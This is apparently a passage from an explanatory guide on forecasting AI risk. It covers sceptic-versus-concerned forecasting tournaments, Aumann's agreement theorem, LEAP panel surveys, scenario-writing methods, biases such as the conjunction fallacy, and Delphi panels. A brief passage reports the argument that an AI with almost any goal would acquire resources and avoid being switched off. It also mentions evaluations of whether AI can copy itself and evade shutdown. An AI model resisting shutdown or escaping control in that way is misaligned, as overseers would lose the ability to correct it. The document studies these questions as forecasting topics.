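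The groups differed more about the distant future, but both thought that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. A participant then suggested asking about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

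| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The medians in a column come from separate answers, so they needn't add up to 100%.) Over the thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. Even before 2100, the gap on this question was less than fivefold, versus more than a hundredfold for existential catastrophe. The sceptics mainly expected things to happen later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, and that machines would take much longer to master physical work than mental work.

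Agreement about the year 3023 should carry little weight, since no forecaster has a track record over such a long period. The more useful lesson is that the headline question hid some of the scenarios. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. The sceptics also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group. An organiser who asked only about extinction would have missed both scenarios and concluded that the sceptics expected nothing unusual.

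The remaining explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, which would have divided them on other subjects too. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for AI to wipe out humanity or for humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent.

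One participant noticed that the two groups were multiplying the probabilities of different things. Sceptics listed the steps needed for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the steps needed for it to survive. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires four events, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then 0.8%. Suppose a concerned participant thinks survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is then 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of disaster. None of these inputs seems extreme, but the results are about as far apart as the two groups' average forecasts. The sceptic's figure is too low if disaster can arrive by a route that isn't on the list, and the concerned participant's is too high if humanity could survive one of the failures. An organiser can learn more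 by asking the two which list is incomplete than by asking them to agree on a number in between.

### How much weight the two studies can bear

The sceptics of 2023 had already been through one persuasion tournament and finished with forecasts below 1%. The organisers had in effect chosen people whom argument had failed to persuade, so it is not very surprising that it failed again. They also chose the concerned group selectively, since they wanted people who could present that view clearly and took their first recommendations from a single foundation. The 2022 sample was similarly skewed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Neither study shows how AI researchers in general would respond to a good argument.

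Each group had eleven people, so its median is one person's forecast. No comparison group made the same forecasts over the same two months without debating, so there is no reliable way to tell how much of the small movement came from argument and how much from news. Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

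Definitions also caused trouble. A future in which AI takes control and keeps some millions of people alive did not count as an existential catastrophe, though many people who worry about AI would call it one. Even the death of 60% of humanity within five years might not count. When asked about that outcome separately, the concerned group gave a median probability of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%. The gap was still large, so the definition explains only some of the disagreement. The rule for deciding whether AI had caused the catastrophe was not neutral either, since it relied on a panel of researchers employed by the project's funder.

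### Why reasonable people did not converge

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes persistent disagreement look strange. It concerns Bayesian agents, who start with a prior (the probability they give an event before seeing any evidence) and revise it by the rules of probability to get a posterior. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states that if such agents have the same prior, and their posteriors and rationality are common knowledge, then their posteriors must be identical. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

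Anderson and Holt's light and dark urns give a simple illustration. Anna draws a light ball and announces a 67% chance of the light urn. Ben draws a dark ball and announces 33%. Each can now work out what the other drew. The two draws cancel out, so both move to 50%.

The general proof uses averages. If Anna's posterior is common knowledge, she would give the event the same probability, p, in every situation that the common knowledge leaves open. Her probability based on the common knowledge alone is an average of her probabilities in those situations, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, Ben's is q. But both are based on the same prior and the same common knowledge, so p and q must be equal.

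If Ben instead believes from the start that the experimenter rarely picks the light urn, and gives it a 1% chance, he and Anna can tell each other everything they saw and still finish with Anna at 50% and Ben at 1%, without either having made a mistake. The assumption that people start from the same probabilities is the one that most clearly fails in the debate about AI, because the two groups started from different ones and had no experimenter to tell them which were right.

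Forecasters with different priors can move further apart in percentage points after seeing the same evidence, even if they all update correctly. If one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both learn something that is a hundred times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, they should move to about 97% and 9%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 88. If the evidence is instead ten times more likely in a safe world, they should move to about 3.2% and 0.01%, which nearly closes the gap.

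The other assumptions mostly failed too. Participants knew each other's forecasts fairly well in 2023, when they discussed them on a shared platform, but in the 2022 tournament Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how much risk other people saw. Neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to treat its forecasts as strong evidence, so they lacked common knowledge of rationality. Participants also did not always revise their forecasts as they expected. Concerned forecasters often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several of them then lowered their estimates because of policy.

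Aumann's theorem doesn't say which side should move, or that anyone should aim for agreement, which a panel can also reach by mere copying.

### Worldview, theory or loyalty

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises in such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In that classification, the important differences in the 2023 collaboration seem to have been causal. Both sides expected powerful AI this century, and several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was too high, so the two sides disagreed more about what powerful systems would do and how well people would respond than about what would be built or whether extinction mattered.

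The two groups differed in how much they trusted theory, which helps to explain why they couldn't settle these causal questions. Many concerned participants accepted arguments with several steps, such as the claim that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics understood this argument but wanted to see AI systems behave that way. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. If this explanation is right, more debate could never have achieved much, because it would mostly have added theoretical arguments, which the sceptics discounted.

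Karger and colleagues favour a less flattering explanation for what happened in 2022: people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon show whether they are wrong. They report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. But a difference in worldview would produce the same pattern, because a belief about superintelligent machines implies little about next year's test scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results so far, neither side has been more accurate in the short run.

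Loyalty to one's own camp may also have made forecasters harder to persuade. One participant wondered whether strong team identities in the 2022 tournament had made both sides stubborn. In 2023 the sceptics said the most informative development for them would be superforecasters becoming worried about AI. The concerned group ranked a change of mind among AI safety researchers nearly as high, but the median sceptic thought that news irrelevant. Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers, though they look tribal, mostly reflect participants treating their peers as a source of information. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important.

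The correlation between risks is better evidence that something broader than AI was involved. In 2022, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Facts about AI can't explain that pattern, but a general view of how fragile the world is could, as could personality or social circle. Neither study can separate these explanations, because the sceptics and the concerned differed in profession, social circle and working habits at the same time. Different priors and different trust in theory explain most of the observations without assuming anyone was dishonest, which is a reason to consider them first.

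This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked with their opponents and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought they now had a better understanding of when each theory applied. A forecasting panel can make similar progress without changing its forecasts, as the 2023 collaboration did when it found that much of the dispute was about timing.

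The setting also helps to explain why nobody gave in to the other side, whereas many of Asch's participants gave in to the majority. Each member of the 2023 panel had ten allies and a position to defend, and Bond and Smith found less conformity when the majority came from another social group. An organiser who recruits a single dissenter to a panel of sceptics shouldn't expect that person to hold out as well.

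### What moved opinion later

A larger group of forecasters changed its view of AI between 2025 and 2026 without an organized debate between two camps. These forecasters belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the standing panel that was asked in spring 2026 when AGI would arrive. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. In summer 2025 LEAP asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

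According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Their most common first choice was level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

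The averages don't show how much the changes varied between participants. Over the same nine months, about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. That 11% came to think AI would matter much less than they had thought.

The most likely cause of the overall rise is AI progress, which was rapid even while the survey was open. LEAP asked experts to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before it closed, the evaluation organisation METR had published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

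This fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that they would be persuaded by demonstrations rather than theory. The concerned participants who lowered their forecasts that spring were also reacting mostly to events, specifically the political response to AI. Together, the studies suggest that organisers who want to learn from a divided panel should ask its members the same questions again after circumstances have changed, rather than rely on one long debate.

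The comparison is loose, though. LEAP asked about the size of AI's impact, while the earlier studies asked about extinction and collapse, and a forecaster can expect enormous effects that are mostly good. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. LEAP also had different members, chosen in a different way, who had nine months to hear arguments from everyone else. Nobody has yet made a direct comparison, which would require asking one panel the same question about catastrophe after a debate and again after a year of news.

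## Writing the scenarios and the questions about them

A panel can only give probabilities to scenarios that somebody has written down. The organisers of the 2023 collaboration would have missed the scenario where powerful AI exists but nobody deploys it widely if they had not asked about it. Usually a few staff members write the list of scenarios before any forecaster sees it. Their choices determine which minority views the panel can express, and their wording can raise or lower the probabilities without any new evidence.

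### From a decision to a set of stories

Companies and armies developed scenario planning after the Second World War. Its best-known practitioner, Pierre Wack, led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s and described it in two Harvard Business Review articles in 1985. His team began by combining different outcomes of the obvious uncertainties, which taught managers little they didn't already know. The team then tried to separate what was still open from what was already bound to happen. Wack compared this to seeing heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges and knowing that floods will soon reach the cities downstream. In the oil market, several exporting countries already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production to meet growing demand. Shell's managers therefore read about a sharp rise in oil prices before it happened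 in late 1973.

This story made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because it describes one success at one company and comes from the man who ran the exercise.

Peter Schwartz, who led the scenario team at Shell, set out the usual procedure in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Planners start from a focal question, which is a decision somebody has to make, such as how much a ministry should spend on retraining office workers. They list the driving forces that could affect it, such as the price of computing power or the strictness of regulation, and rank them by importance and uncertainty. Important forces that are predictable go into every scenario. The planners then often cross the two most important and most uncertain forces in a two-by-two grid. If these are the speed of AI progress and the number of companies that control the best systems, one cell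 is fast progress controlled by a few companies. Each cell becomes a story with a memorable name.

A grid is easy to explain, but it leaves out a lot. If nine yes-or-no uncertainties matter, they can combine in 512 ways. Each of the grid's four cells then contains 128 combinations, and the writers turn only one of those into a story. A panel member whose unusual view concerns an uncertainty that isn't on the grid, such as whether robots will keep pace with software, won't find a cell for it.

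Wack preferred a set of three scenarios, one that described what managers already expected and exposed the weak points in that view, and two that departed from it. Other planners arrange their scenarios along a single line, from slow change to fast. Schwartz warned against sets of three because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. In morphological analysis, a more thorough alternative, planners list every combination of several factors and strike out those that make no sense.

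Whatever the method, the writers then check each scenario for consistency. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker suggested in 1995 that they ask whether the trends fit the time frame, whether the outcomes can occur together, and whether powerful people would accept their position in the scenario. A scenario in which AI puts a third of office workers out of a job by 2028 and no government reacts would fail the last test.

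### How the writers of AI scenarios chose them

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis to develop a set of AI scenarios. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They dropped those that mainly caused the others, such as a public backlash, or mainly resulted from them, such as job losses, and kept nine. They gave each a yes-or-no definition. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast. The staff then removed combinations of answers they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with help from 20 outside experts.

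A rule that excludes just one pairing of two factors eliminates a quarter of the 512 combinations. CFG excluded an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, since it thought that governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority. It also excluded futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider these futures unlikely. Together the two rules remove 224 combinations. Someone who reads only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that freely available models are bound to lead to large-scale misuse.

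A consistency check can remove a scenario by accident. Unless there was an international treaty, CFG ruled out any future that had both a "clear front-runner", meaning a developer at least a year ahead of all others, and a "narrow" American lead over China, meaning a lead of less than a year. These conflict if the front-runner is American. But if it is Chinese, the American lead is negative and so counts as narrow. Taken literally, the rule therefore removes the future in which China is clearly ahead. Organisers can guard against such mistakes by listing what they removed and why, and showing the list to someone who didn't write the rules.

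Outside experts can also suggest scenarios that the writers missed. CFG's staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long stand-off. The final set includes both endings.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, took a much simpler approach. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out three scenarios for progress by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. The table compares this approach with those of the British and OECD scenario writers.

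| Scenarios | How the writers chose them | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, cut to 13, from which experts chose five | Deliberately none |
| OECD | Four speeds of AI progress | None, because the evidence was too thin |
| CFG | 512 combinations of nine factors, filtered and grouped into about ten stories | Considered, then rejected |
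| LEAP | Three levels of AI capability in 2030 | The institute asked its panel for percentages |

CFG left out probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions leading to it. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep scenarios on the list of things to prepare for. But readers who get no probabilities may make up their own, and ten stories of similar length can look equally likely. CFG did give growth rates for the computing power used in the largest AI training run, which at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the scenarios where progress stalls and 3.5 in those where it takes off. These precise figures make the scenarios easier to compare, but they aren't evidence that any of them will happen.

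### What scenarios do to judgement

Scenarios can help people admit how little they know. In experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities with and without the help of scenarios. Scenarios generally made the ranges wider, though scenarios that were too extreme could have the opposite effect. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker thought the method worked because people believe detailed stories too readily, and this bias can counter their overconfidence in a single forecast.

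The same readiness to believe detailed stories can distort probabilities. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break.

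Most scenarios combine many developments, all of which must happen for the whole scenario to come true. If a scenario contains ten developments and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. Every detail the writers add makes the scenario easier to imagine but less likely to happen in full.

Dividing an event into parts also raises its judged probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events by their "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's support divided by the combined support for A and B. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 9, so the judged probability of a catastrophe is 10%. If an organiser describes the same catastrophe as "one caused by misuse,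 an accident or loss of control", and each cause has a support of 0.6, the catastrophe's total support is 1.8 and its judged probability rises to 1.8 divided by 10.8, or about 17%.

Tversky and Koehler tested the idea by asking students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

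The number of options also affects people's answers, even when the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that answers lean towards an equal split among the options the organiser offers. They called this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possible futures are divided up. Their explanation is that people start with equal probabilities and then don't adjust them enough. Suppose a forecaster believes that rapid AI progress has a 10% chance, but gives an answer that puts 70% of the weight on that belief and 30% on an equal split. If the options are rapid progress or not, the forecaster will say 22%. If rapid progress is one of three options, the answer falls to 17%, and if it is one of five, to 13%.

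Fox and Clemen found less of this bias among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Members of an AI panel know a lot about AI but have little direct evidence about 2040, so they may well show it too.

The most worrying evidence for a panel organiser comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of political experts' forecasts over nearly two decades. Tetlock asked some experts to work through scenarios for the future of Canada, including its break-up, and for the future of Japan. The experts gave each outcome a higher probability after imagining how it could happen, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas. They otherwise forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain the world through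 one big idea, but they found it easier to believe in many different stories. The exercises did not make the forecasts more accurate overall.

These results are compatible with Schoemaker's. Imagining other futures helps people who are too sure of one, but it can lead people who are already open to many possibilities to assign too much probability to all of them. An organiser could raise the probability that forecasters assign to a minority scenario just by splitting it into four vivid stories, but the increase would not be evidence that the scenario is more likely.

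### Repairs

A simple precaution is to add the option "none of these" for futures that the writers didn't think of, though forecasters will probably underestimate its probability. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed some people a full diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and showed others a version with several major causes missing. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. People tend to overlook what is missing from a list, so organisers should ask for examples of what "none of these" might include before they ask for its probability.

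Organisers can also require the probabilities to add up to 100%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that used LEAP's three scenarios and asked for economic forecasts conditional on them. The researchers invited participants to revise answers that failed the consistency checks. Requiring a total of 100% only makes sense if exactly one of the options must happen, so it would not suit the British scenarios, which can overlap.

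Letting forecasters reconsider their numbers is better than shrinking them by formula. Suppose the correct probabilities for three scenarios are 5%, 35% and 60%, but a forecaster who judges each separately says 15%, 50% and 70%, a total of 135%. Dividing each number by 1.35 brings the total to 100% and gives about 11%, 37% and 52%. The least likely scenario still has more than twice its correct probability, because rescaling reduces every number by the same proportion, regardless of how much the story inflated it.

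Partition dependence is a reason to ask the question in more than one way. An organiser can randomly give half the panel three options and the other half five, with rapid progress defined identically in both. If the first half gives rapid progress a 17% chance and the second gives it 13%, about four percentage points depend on the form of the question. Averaging the two won't necessarily give the right answer, but readers will know not to attach much importance to a difference of that size between two groups of experts.

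LEAP's first survey contained a second partition, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. Experts gave a probability for each of six levels on the Technological Richter Scale, from 5 to 10. On average, they gave 32% to the top two levels combined, close to the third that an equal split would give. This may be a coincidence, since they gave 63% to the top three levels, for which an equal split would give 50%. The institute could have tested this by showing half the panel a version with the top two levels merged into one.

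To test whether vivid detail is inflating a forecast, organisers can ask the panel for a probability after giving a one-sentence definition of the scenario, then ask again after the panel has read the full story. If the probability jumps, they can ask members which fact in the story was new to them. A member who can't name one may have raised their estimate only because the story was easy to imagine.

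### Attaching questions to scenarios

In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed the larger change of starting with a set of scenarios and working backwards from each to a cluster of questions that will resolve soon. Forecasters answer these questions and update their answers as news comes in. A series of answers can make one scenario more credible than another, though no single answer will reveal which is unfolding. Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to combine the two methods because scenario planners look far ahead but seldom find out whether their work improved anyone's judgement, while forecasting tournaments measure accuracy but mostly on narrow questions that resolve within months.

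CFG's scenarios already contain material for such questions. They include yearly projections of the best AI score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, which stood at 0.75 in 2024. The score usually rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the scenarios with gradual progress, and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. An organiser could ask whether the best score will rise by more than 0.15 next year. CFG offers these figures only as illustrations, so the answer would be only modest evidence of which pace is closer to reality.

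A panel can keep monitoring a minority scenario without raising its probability. For example, it may give rapid progress a 5% chance and still check every six months whether early signs of it have appeared. Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining forecasts with scenario planning, partly because an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a particular policy would change the probability.

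Some organisations have tried parts of this. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus brought forecasters and subject specialists together for two days to evaluate policies on AI risk using both methods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a yearly survey whose questions help track one scenario, in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock argued for the combination but did not test it, so it remains unproven that panels using it forecast better than panels that just answer good questions.

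### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's question about AI progress illustrates how hard it is to word a scenario question. Careful researchers wrote it and the answers attracted a lot of attention, but critics found serious faults within weeks of publication. The table gives part of each scenario's description.

| By the end of 2030, AI can | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
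| do freelance programming | about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | almost all jobs of up to five days | everything, at least as well as any human freelancer |
| write fiction | respectable short stories | novels that need only normal editing | novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| help with research | literature reviews and data analysis | rapid improvements to existing technologies | years of work in months or even days |
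| do housework | load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | do so in any American home, as fast as most people | wash up anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing |

The institute told panellists to consider what AI could do, whether or not people were using it, and to count only abilities that were reliable and cost no more than a human professional. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It plans to resolve the question by asking the panel in December 2030. In the first survey, the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

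#### No option for stagnation

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, so someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032, and worried that panellists would take the slow scenario as a baseline and raise their expectations.

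One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and the question was not meant to cover the extremes. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Believers in stagnation could still answer, as the reply says, but their answers look the same as those of people who expect steady improvement, so nobody can tell how many of them there were. Murphy and colleagues then blurred the difference in the report by summarising the 28% as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", which is much closer to Bouchard's missing scenario than to the slow one. LEAP tested only one version, so we don't know whether a fourth option would have changed the other percentages.

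Bouchard's objection is now weaker for software than for robots. After the Mythos result of May 2026, the programming part of the slow scenario no longer seems ambitious, but the result is little evidence about whether robots can handle dishwashers. An organiser would still want to know how many panellists expected stagnation, even if they were wrong.

#### "Best match" became "will happen"

When the institute announced the results, it reported a 23% chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. But that scenario can be the best match for the world without either achievement, because the world only has to resemble it more than the moderate one. If AI outperforms every freelance programmer in 2030 but still can't fix a tap, some panellists will probably choose "rapid". For the scenario to come true in full, every listed achievement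 would have to happen, which must be less likely than the scenario being the best match. The institute accepted this criticism and agreed to restore the "best match" qualification.

#### A share of votes is not a probability

The remaining fault, which was harder to see, was that LEAP had asked for the percentage of panellists who would choose each scenario but reported the answers as that scenario's probability. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%, but it isn't 55%.

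The blogger titotal worked out the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), which distinguishes three questions:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The report's main text presented the answers as if LEAP had asked for the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described a question closer to the one about the panel's choice, but the survey had asked for the percentage of panellists.

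Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" correctly is then 0.23 × 0.90, or about 21%, and the probability that it chooses "rapid" wrongly is 0.77 × 0.20, or about 15%. The expert should therefore give a 36% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", even though they give rapid progress itself only a 23% chance. If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would be 28%.

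Asking for the percentage of panellists adds another complication, because the best answer depends on how the organisers score it, and few people will work that out in the middle of a long survey. Suppose the expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will if it isn't. The average of these percentages, weighted by the probability of each case, is again 36%. That is the best answer if the organisers score the squared error, as titotal says LEAP does. If they scored the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the percentage in the more likely case.

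The calculation can also work backwards, from an expert's answer to their belief. An expert who makes the same assumptions about the panel and answers 23% must believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If the expert expects 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, instead of 20%, the same answer implies a belief of about 16%. So the published average of 23% could reflect very different beliefs about AI, depending on how often the experts expected one another to choose wrongly.

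It is also unclear which question the panellists thought they were answering. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and the scenario descriptions filled more than two pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. If many panellists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report may have been roughly right by accident.

#### The institute's defence and a better question

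The institute had good reason to bring the panel into the question, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a question about progress itself would then be difficult to score. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give useful information by predicting what others will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

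The last point is fair to the report as a whole, but this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and people were likely to quote the answer on its own. The need for scoring justifies asking about the panel's verdict, but doesn't explain why the institute asked for a percentage of panellists instead of the probability of a particular verdict. Not every question had to be scored, either. In the same survey, LEAP asked about the Technological Richter Scale with no plan to resolve the question, and offered prizes for well-explained answers instead.

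By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and its announcement. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. This wording describes the answers accurately, but the correction can't supply the experts' probabilities because LEAP never asked for them.

titotal suggested asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice. They could also estimate how many panellists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Organisers can score the questions about the panel and use the first to learn what members believe about AI. For a minority scenario the separation is essential, because a member who gives rapid progress 40% may also expect most colleagues to deny that it has happened.

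Two later surveys asked for probabilities instead of a percentage of votes. For its AGI question in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP for the probability that most of the panel would agree. Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each of the three scenarios to be the best match. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average and superforecasters gave it 12.6%, well below the 23% from LEAP's experts. The new wording may explain part of the difference, but the survey also had different participants and took place months later.

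## Running the panel so that dissent is voiced and recorded

A well-worded question doesn't help a minority scenario if nobody on the panel believes in it or the only believer keeps quiet. Recruitment determines who is on the panel, and the procedure affects how much the members learn about each other's views. Researchers have designed procedures for expert panels since the early 1950s and have tested some of them on questions with known answers.

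### Who is on the panel

Organisers often find experts by asking other experts. Suppose a fifth of the researchers in a field expect rapid AI progress, but when the other researchers nominate someone, they choose a person who expects it only one time in twenty. If these other researchers nominate a whole panel of ten, there is a 60% chance that nobody on it expects rapid progress. If the organisers drew ten names at random from the field, the chance would be 11%.

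Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, review the evidence on expert panels and report that neither credentials nor peers' recommendations correlate with the quality of judgements about uncertain facts. They suggest recruiting people who differ in knowledge, experience, age and gender, as a rough substitute for differences in how people think. An organiser of an AI panel can look for those differences more directly by asking candidates for a quick forecast before choosing among them.

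Self-selection narrows the range further. People who volunteer for a panel on AI risk probably take the subject more seriously than people who ignore the invitation. Some volunteers also drop out, as about half of the experts did in the 2022 tournament. Organisers can keep the views of those who leave on record by collecting a forecast from everyone on the day they accept.

The usual advice on panel size doesn't account for minority views. According to Hanea and colleagues, five to twelve members are enough for a fairly stable average, since one outlier can sway a smaller group and each member beyond the twelfth adds very little. But if 5% of a field holds some view, a random panel of ten has a 40% chance of including anyone who holds it, and a 9% chance of including at least two. For a panel of thirty, the chances are 79% and 45%. A second dissenter matters because, as Asch found, people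 resist a majority much better with an ally. An organiser with room for ten people therefore has to look for dissenters deliberately.

Recruiting two opposed camps guarantees disagreement, but it has drawbacks. The 2023 collaboration took the median sceptic 80 hours, and people who join as members of a side may feel they have to defend it. The panel's average also depends on how many people are recruited from each camp. If every sceptic says 0.1% and every concerned member says 25%, the mean is about 12.6% with equal numbers of each and 2.6% with nine sceptics for each concerned member. Neither figure shows what the field thinks, so organisers who recruit by camp should report the camps separately. They should also keep some places for people in the middle, who have less to defend.

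### Delphi

Delphi began at RAND when Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts answered questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that their estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. The highest estimate thus went from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest, though nobody has ever found out whether the final range was right.

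Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, explained the method with a question about AI. A panel estimated the year in which a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. It worked in four rounds:

1. Each member gave a year without seeing the other answers, which ran as late as 2100.
2. The organisers sent everyone the median and the range that contained the middle half of the answers. Members could revise their own, and anyone still outside that range had to give a reason.
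3. The organisers circulated a summary of the reasons. Members could revise again, and anyone still outside the range had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them.
4. The organisers circulated these criticisms, and members gave their final answers.

The final median was 1990, much earlier than before, and the middle half of the answers had narrowed considerably, to between 1985 and 2000. Helmer attributed both changes to convincing arguments. But no machine passed the test by 2000, so every date in that range was too early. One question can't discredit a method, but this one shows that panel members can persuade each other to agree on a wrong answer even when their contributions are anonymous.

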